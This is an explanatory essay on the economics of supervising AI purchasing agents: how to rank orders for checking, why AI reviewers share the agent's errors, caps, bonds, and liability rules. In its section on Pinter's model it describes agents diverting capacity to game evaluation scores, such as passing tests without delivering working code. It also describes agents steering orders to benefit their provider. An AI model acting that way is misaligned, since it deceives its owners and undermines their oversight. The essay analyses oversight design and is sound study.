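So far the firm has wanted careful work and had trouble getting it. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show how AI can lead a firm to stop asking for it. In their model, careful work always succeeds, while careless work succeeds only some of the time. The firm cannot see effort or pay less than zero. To get careful work, it must pay at least this much for a success:

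(extra cost of careful work) / (chance that careless work fails)

The $40 bonus comes from the same formula, as $2 divided by 5%. In the contracting paradox, a more reliable agent reduces the denominator. Fahn and colleagues study a change in the numerator. They assume that AI makes all work easier, but merely acceptable work most of all, which widens the gap between careless and careful effort.

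Suppose a success is worth $80 to the firm and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. The worker's effort costs him $10 if he is careful and $6 if he is careless, and he could gain $4 elsewhere. The firm has to pay $20 for careful work, which leaves it $60. It would pay $10 for careless work and keep $54 on average, so it chooses to pay for careful work.

AI then cuts the cost of careful effort to $9 and of careless effort to $3. Careful work now requires a wage of $30 and leaves the firm $50, while careless work costs the firm $7 and leaves it $57, so the firm switches to careless work. Its profit falls from $60 to $57, and the worker's gain falls from $10 to $4, even though AI made both kinds of work easier.

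A firm that controlled the use of AI would not adopt it in this case. But Fahn and colleagues note that workers often use AI tools on their own, and that a worker gains from doing so as long as his pay scheme stays the same. For a reviewer, the change might mean working through a short checklist without being responsible for judging the order. More divergences would then get through because the firm was no longer paying the reviewer to use judgment.

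The result reverses if AI reduces the effort of careful checking more than that of careless checking. If a tool showed the original request next to the order and cut the effort of a full check from $2 to $1, every bonus calculated above would halve. Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, including AI tools that help people audit other AI systems.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

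An AI system can also do the whole review. It needs no bonus, and a check may cost only cents. But it may misread the same instruction or rely on the same misleading product page as the agent, and so approve the result.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check an agent's work creates false confidence. Because AI checks are cheap, firms are willing to pay for checks on many more tasks, so the share of work that appears verified holds steady or rises. But if the agent and the checker fail in the same ways, the agent can drift further from what people want while the records still look good. The economists model this by multiplying η, the rate at which alignment worsens when oversight falls behind, by a factor for correlated errors. They suggest this factor could be much greater than 1 but do not estimate it.

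Other researchers have measured how often AI models make mistakes together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences in each pair were related. A model was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean they always erred together. With *k* reviewers and an average correlation *r*, the number of independent reviewers they are worth is

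*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the nine models, this is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of these pairs. But the pattern also held on a different kind of reasoning task and when the models judged which of two answers was better.

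A correlation of 0.39 between the agent's errors and an AI reviewer's would let many more bad orders through. Suppose each would get 5% of orders wrong, and the reviewer approves a bad order whenever both err on it. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would catch 95% of the agent's bad orders and miss 0.25 per 100 orders placed. With the correlation, it would catch 58% and miss 2.1 per 100. If both improved to a 1% error rate and the correlation stayed the same, the reviewer would still miss about 40% of the bad orders.

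This reviewer is still worth paying for, since at 10 cents an order it costs $10 a month and prevents about $580 of losses. But an owner who assumes independent errors would expect a 0.25% divergence rate after the review and see no reason to check anything else. At the true rate of 2.1%, the owner's $4 check is barely worth making.

The correlation in purchasing could be higher or lower than in Kohli's tests, and it depends on which models are used. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Differences in accuracy can explain part of such a gap, because a model that is rarely wrong can have few errors in common with another.

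Choosing a reviewer from another company helps, but may not be enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed do not eliminate their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or a basic design, and substantially more correlated between accurate models. If that continues, agents and AI reviewers will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they will share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

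An owner may make the reviewer more independent of the agent by giving it different information. Moehring found that a slightly weaker AI can help a person more if it learned from information the person lacks. Similarly, an AI reviewer that reads the original request and the shop's own cart could catch an error that the agent's summary hides. In the failed pizza order described earlier, the agent's log listed three items when the cart held only two.

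Planted errors can also test an AI reviewer, but invented ones may make it seem more reliable than it is. It might catch every wrong quantity the owner inserts and still misjudge whether a hotel is "near the beach" in the same way the agent does. The agent's own past mistakes are a better test because they show whether the reviewer misses the same things the agent missed.

Many firms will want a person to check the orders the AI reviewer approves. The contracting paradox then returns in a stronger form, because the AI reviewer has already removed the errors that were easiest for it to find. Only 2.1 divergences remain per 100 orders, instead of five, so the bonus per correct order needed to keep the human reviewer reading rises from $40 to about $95.

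## How much an owner should check

The 2% threshold applies to an average purchase, but purchases differ. Suppose the owner's 100 monthly purchases fall into three groups.

| Group | Purchases | Worth if good | Divergence rate | Loss if uncaught | Full check | Loss avoided per check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small routine orders | 80 | $30 | 0.5% | $120 | 1.5 minutes, $3 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
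| Large orders | 12 | $180 | 2% | $500 | 4 minutes, $8 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Unfamiliar sellers | 8 | $55 | 10% | $150 | 4 minutes, $8 | $15 | $3.75 |

As in the original example, a good purchase on this list is worth $50 on average, an uncaught divergence loses $200 and a check costs $4. The overall divergence rate is 1.44%, so an owner who applied the 2% threshold to the whole list would check nothing and lose $288 a month.

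### Which purchases to check

The owner should start with the purchases where a minute of checking avoids the most loss. For a purchase with divergence rate *q* and loss *L* that takes *t* minutes to check, this is

*q* × *L* / *t*

The owner's time is worth $2 a minute, so a check is worth making if it prevents more than $2 in losses for each minute it takes. Orders from unfamiliar sellers are the most worth checking, even though a large order that goes wrong loses more than three times as much. Full checks of routine orders save far less than the owner's time is worth. A ten-second glance that caught half of the routine divergences would also fall short, costing 33 cents of the owner's time and saving only 30 cents, although a brief look can be better than either a full check or none, as it slightly was in Lijo's experiment.

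| Plan | Minutes | Cost of checking | Undetected, in total | Unseen loss | Owner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all | 200 | $400 | 0 | $0 | $400 |
| Check none | 0 | $0 | 1.44 | $288 | $288 |
| Only large orders | 48 | $96 | 1.20 | $168 | $264 |
| Only unfamiliar sellers | 32 | $64 | 0.64 | $168 | $232 |
| Unfamiliar sellers and large orders | 80 | $160 | 0.40 | $48 | $208 |
| One hour: 8 unfamiliar, 7 large | 60 | $120 | 0.50 | $98 | $218 |
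| One hour: 8 unfamiliar, 5 large, 5 routine | 59.5 | $119 | 0.52 | $115 | $234 |

Checking only the large orders, a natural rule of thumb, saves just $24 compared with checking nothing. Checking the unfamiliar sellers as well raises the saving to $80.

If the owner has only an hour, five large orders go unchecked. In the last row, the owner skips two more large orders to make time for five random checks of routine orders, which adds $16 to the monthly cost. These checks give the owner some information about the 80 orders that would otherwise go unchecked. By the 3/*k* rule, two years of clean checks at this pace would show that routine orders diverge less than 2.5% of the time, the threshold for checking them. The owner should also choose at random which five large orders to skip, so that the agent can't predict which ones will go unread.

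These figures assume that the owner knows the three divergence rates. An owner who checks all eight unfamiliar sellers finds about ten divergences a year, enough for a rough estimate. The 12 large orders a month produce only about three a year, too few to distinguish a 2% rate from the 1.6% below which checking them isn't worthwhile. If the true rate were 1%, checking all 12 would waste only $36 a month.

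Suppose the agent improves and all three rates halve. A check of a large order then avoids $5 of losses, and a check of an unfamiliar seller avoids $7.50. Each check costs $8, so the owner stops checking. Undetected divergences rise from 0.40 to 0.72 a month and the unseen loss triples, from $48 to $144, so all three steps of the claim hold. The owner is still better off, because their total cost falls from $208 to $144.

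The ranking also assumes that a check can still prevent the whole loss. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly recommends ranking AI answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm an error would do and what the review costs. In a test on public data, this did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of the remaining exposure and better on another, though the result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers could fix. For the owner of a purchasing agent, an order from an unfamiliar seller drops to the bottom of the list once the money has gone and no refund is possible.

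### Caps, records, delays and random checks

Besides choosing what to check, the owner can change the numbers in the table.

**Caps.** A spending cap limits how much the agent can lose, but a cap that simply blocks orders also blocks good ones. If the owner barred all large orders, the agent would avoid $120 of losses a month and forgo about $2,117 worth of good purchases. Barring unfamiliar sellers would avoid another $120 of losses and forgo $396 worth of good purchases. Without a check, blocking an order makes sense only if its chance of diverging is more than

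(worth if good) / (worth if good + loss)

which is about 26% for large orders and 27% for unfamiliar sellers.

A cap that refers larger orders to the owner avoids this cost, but the owner then has to check those orders. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example with limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor by itself, while a $50,000 proposal to a new vendor goes to a manager. Her approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits.

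A cap on each purchase doesn't stop an agent from making too many purchases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents, warns that payments that are each valid can together exceed what the owner intended, through repetition, splitting or timing. With a limit of $60 per purchase, for example, an employee could divert $200 by placing four $50 orders.

Limits on an agent's total spending or number of orders help contain losses. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, already allows cumulative budgets and a maximum number of repeat payments, according to *ActWithin* (2026). Limits over shorter periods stop losses sooner. If each order is $200 and a faulty update makes every order wrong, a limit of 120 orders a month allows a loss of $24,000, while a limit of 30 a week stops the agent at $6,000 in the first week. But if the owner needs 35 orders in a busy week, the weekly limit holds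 up five that are probably good.

A clearer record makes each check faster. If showing the original request beside the item on the order page halved the time for a check, the owner with the improved agent would resume checking large orders and orders from unfamiliar sellers. Undetected divergences would fall from 0.72 to 0.20 a month, and the total cost would fall from $144 to $104. The clearer record is therefore worth up to $40 a month to this owner, which has to cover the time spent writing requests precisely enough to compare with the orders.

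Software can do some checks without the owner. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI agents accept dishonest charges. Of the 141 scam events it recorded, 112 were repeat charges or prices above the list price, which a buyer's software can catch by comparing each charge with past receipts and list prices.

If such software caught the same share of divergences among the original agent's unfamiliar sellers, the rate of uncaught divergences would fall from 10% to about 2%. An $8 check would then prevent only about $3 of losses, so the owner could skip it. Undetected losses would be about $25 a month, while checking all eight by hand would cost $64. But real sellers may cheat in ways that leave no trace in a receipt, so the software might catch a smaller share.

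Checking an order after payment prevents a loss only if the owner can still cancel and get the money back. Under the plan that covers unfamiliar sellers and large orders, $160 of checking can prevent $240 of losses, a gain of $80. If delaying an order by a day to allow cancellation costs $1, delaying the 20 orders the owner checks costs $20 and leaves a gain of $60. Delaying all 100 orders would cost $100, which is more than the original gain.

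A refund right also lets the owner benefit from errors discovered without checking. Suppose the owner notices half of the divergent routine orders when they arrive, and returning one recovers $90 of the $120 loss. The refund right then saves $18 a month, or about 22 cents per routine order. If sellers charge more than that, it isn't worth buying. The refund right reduces the owner's loss but does not reduce undetected divergence.

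*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes adding a bond, which is money the agent puts at risk before starting a task. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel decides who loses their bond. This would give the company behind a shopping agent something to lose, but both sides would have to tie up money, and the owner would need evidence that the agent chose badly.

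Checking the small random sample costs the owner $15 a month and prevents only $3 of losses, a net cost of $12. It helps keep the owner's estimates up to date. It can also deter diversion if the owner commits to it and draws each check after the agent has placed the order. However, checking five of 80 orders deters an agent only if being caught costs it at least 15 times what it gains, so a provider that earns $2 by steering an order would need a bond of at least $30.

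### Proposals for adjusting oversight

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegation among people and AI agents. It distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, a client's private judgment about a particular task. Under the framework, agents that clients trust little face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with little intervention. The amount of monitoring also depends on how serious the task is and how easily it can be reversed and verified.

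This is much like the owner's ranking and has the same consequence. Tomašev and colleagues count lower monitoring costs as a benefit of higher trust, which is the second step of the claim. They also describe ways to protect a client who has relaxed their monitoring. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system should automatically revoke the agent's permissions. If a task is too hard to verify, the client should keep dividing it until someone can check each part. For example, a request for a family vacation could become one request for flights on stated dates and another for a hotel within a stated distance of the beach.

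They recognize that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The purchasing agent's record could mislead in the same way, since four fifths of its orders are routine. To keep people from approving by habit, they propose that a system require more attention only when a task is serious or uncertain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It also recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and testing reviewers with planted errors.

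Tomašev and colleagues propose that some kinds of task, including financial transactions, have minimum checks that nobody could skip to save money, even when the owner's calculation favors fewer. Applied to all 80 routine orders, such checks would take $240 worth of time and prevent $48 of losses. Tomašev and colleagues defend the rules on the grounds that agents that skip safety checks can undercut those that make them. That argument is stronger when the skipped check would have protected someone other than the owner.

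Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to turn such advice into formulas. The most useful idea concerns what to record. An owner who checks every unfamiliar seller and cancels the bad orders receives only good purchases. Judged by what arrives, the agent looks perfect, though 10% of its choices were wrong. If the owner then stops checking, those 10% get through. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording the agent's success rate both before and after correction. If σ (sigma) is the rate before correction and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the rate after correction is

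σ + (1 − σ)*c*

In one of his examples, an agent that is right 67% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time because reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Only the 67% figure should determine how much freedom the agent gets.

Azevedo also derives how much supervised work to give the agent on each kind of task. His allocation is proportional to

σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

The amount an owner should check is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. It is low for very weak agents, whose work needs too much correction, and for very strong ones, whose work seldom contains an error.

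For the purchasing owner, the formula gives large orders about twice the weight of routine ones and unfamiliar sellers about four times. Ranking by loss avoided per minute gives large orders about six times the weight and unfamiliar sellers about nine. The two differ because the formula leaves out the loss from an error and the time a check takes. Azevedo instead assumes that oversight gets steadily more expensive as it increases, which may suit a large review department better than an owner with 100 orders.

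Another of his formulas gives the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a quality target:

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ)*c*)

If the agent gets 98.56% of purchases right and checks are perfect, an owner who wants 99.5% to be right would have to check about 65 purchases in 100 under the formula. But checking the 20 riskiest orders achieves 99.6%. The formula treats all purchases alike, so it leaves out most of the gain from choosing which ones to check.

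Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before someone has to step in. He divides the margin between its current quality and the minimum acceptable level by the speed at which quality declines. For example, if routine orders diverge 0.5% of the time and the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, they reach their 2.5% threshold after 20 months. His simulations confirmed that this time is inversely proportional to the speed of decline, but the formula overestimated it by about 20%. An update could also raise the rate overnight, which is harder to plan for than a steady decline.

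The tests used simulated data and agents whose behavior did not change when they were checked. They show that the formulas fit the model, but not that a firm would save money by using them. Azevedo did not compare the method with simpler rules, such as sending reviewers the riskiest cases first.

### When the owner's best level is too low

All of these plans minimize the owner's own cost. With the improved agent, the owner stopped checking unfamiliar sellers because an $8 check avoided only $7.50 of losses. If each divergent order also harmed someone else by $50, for example by financing a seller who then cheats other people, the check would avoid $10 of losses in total, so it would be worth making for society but still not for the owner.

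The harm may also be a risk that everyone shares. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy of firms that delegate work to AI agents. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks.

1. Each firm has some AI capacity. Its agent uses part of it for productive work and diverts the rest to a task that raises a score the owner doesn't care about. A coding agent might pass its evaluations without delivering the software the firm needs.
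2. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score. It diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to the score as it takes from expected profit:

   *m* × (marginal profit from useful work) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *b* is the diverted capacity, ψ (psi) is the weight the agent puts on its score, *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal, and *m* is the share of profit the firm expects to keep. Total diversion across firms, *X*, raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. This probability is 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where ξ (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. One firm's diversion hardly changes *X*, so each owner treats the common risk as given.

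Price changes partly limit how much the agents divert. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it.

The common risk has the opposite effect. A disaster would destroy profits but leave the agent's score intact, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and increases diversion. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from each other.

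Owners can reduce diversion by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that stop the agent from getting credit for code that doesn't work. Verification of intensity *s* multiplies ψ by e^(−*s*). Pinter finds that owners may buy too much or too little of it. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents go back to diverting some capacity, and diversion falls by less than each owner expected when deciding alone. Without a common risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. If there is a common risk, each firm's verification also makes disasters less likely for the others, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

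The answer is clearer if firms fund verification by cutting AI capacity. An owner who has chosen both well gets the same return from the last dollar spent on each, so moving a little money from capacity to verification costs the owner almost nothing. If the common risk stayed the same, better control would offset the smaller capacity and useful output would not change. But the common risk falls because agents divert less, which leads them to do more useful work and makes people better off. For a firm with a purchasing agent, the nearest equivalent is to delegate slightly fewer orders and check the rest better.

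Pinter proves this only for small changes that start from owners' best choices, and only when the risk feedback is not too strong. A subsidy for verification could change firms' spending differently, so it would need its own analysis. In an example with two industries, a tax on AI capacity raises or lowers welfare depending on which industry is taxed.

The size of the common risk is unknown. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss in a year is 0.1% to 1.3%. These are guesses, and the low diversion mostly reflects what the AI models assumed. Pinter's model also doesn't count honest failures as diversion, so it is of little use for a shopping agent that picks the wrong weekend by mistake. It fits better when an agent steers orders to benefit its provider, if the steering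 also makes wider losses more likely.

### Who is liable

Holding someone liable for the harm can bring these private decisions closer to what is best for everyone. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares holding an AI system's user liable with holding its developer liable.

In the model, a user such as an engineer chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm other people. An AI system recommends one of them, but it sometimes hallucinates, and its recommendation is then no better than a coin flip. The user can pay to supervise the system, which exposes some of the hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the user can't see whether it has done so.

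If the user is liable for the harm, supervision is efficient, but the developer invests nothing in improving the agent because users can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user no longer has the right incentive to supervise.

One of the paper's numerical examples shows how the value of supervision depends on the system's accuracy. The risky option is worth 4 units to the user, but 30% of the time it causes 20 units of harm to others and the user loses another 4 in reputation. Supervising reduces the user's payoff by 0.2 units and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Under the paper's formulas, a liable user supervises when the system's recommendations are right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range the system is not worth using, and above it the user gains too little from supervising. If the developer is liable instead,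 the user follows every favorable recommendation without supervising, whatever the accuracy.

With these numbers, developer liability produces more total value once the system would be right more than about 83% of the time without further investment. A liable user would still supervise at that point, but the developer's improvements are worth more than the supervision. De Chiara and colleagues therefore expect the best rule to change as AI improves.

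The usual effects can reverse when the user has a lot of reputation at stake. Such a user may supervise more when the developer pays for the harm, because a mediocre system that was too risky to use becomes worth using with supervision. A general improvement in AI can leave both users and developers worse off if it leads users to stop supervising while supervision is still worthwhile. If users get better at catching hallucinations, developers may spend too little on preventing them.

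A third rule makes the user liable only if he did not supervise. This often encourages too much supervision, since a user may check just to shift the blame. Courts would also have to establish whether he checked and sometimes what he found. Tomašev and colleagues warn that firms may also add a person to a chain of AI agents merely to absorb the liability. They would instead require an agent that passes work to other agents to accept full liability for them, or to stop and ask the person it works for.

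A household that bears the whole loss from a bad purchase is in the position of the liable user. It has the right incentive to check, but its agent's provider has little incentive to improve the agent. If the provider had to refund $150 of every $200 loss, it would gain from each divergence it prevented. But the household would then bear only $50 of each loss, so it would stop checking if the divergence rate was below 8%.

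Liability matters less if buyers can see how accurate an agent is. De Chiara and colleagues show that a liable user then pays more for a more accurate system, so the developer invests the right amount and the user still supervises efficiently. Public tests could provide some of this information. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks in which a seller tried to cheat, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

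Buyers would still need to know what a test measures. GPT-6 Astra passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. But when it spent money on research, its answers missed so much that $65.50 of every $100 counted as wasted under the benchmark's scoring rule, and a receipt would not show that waste.
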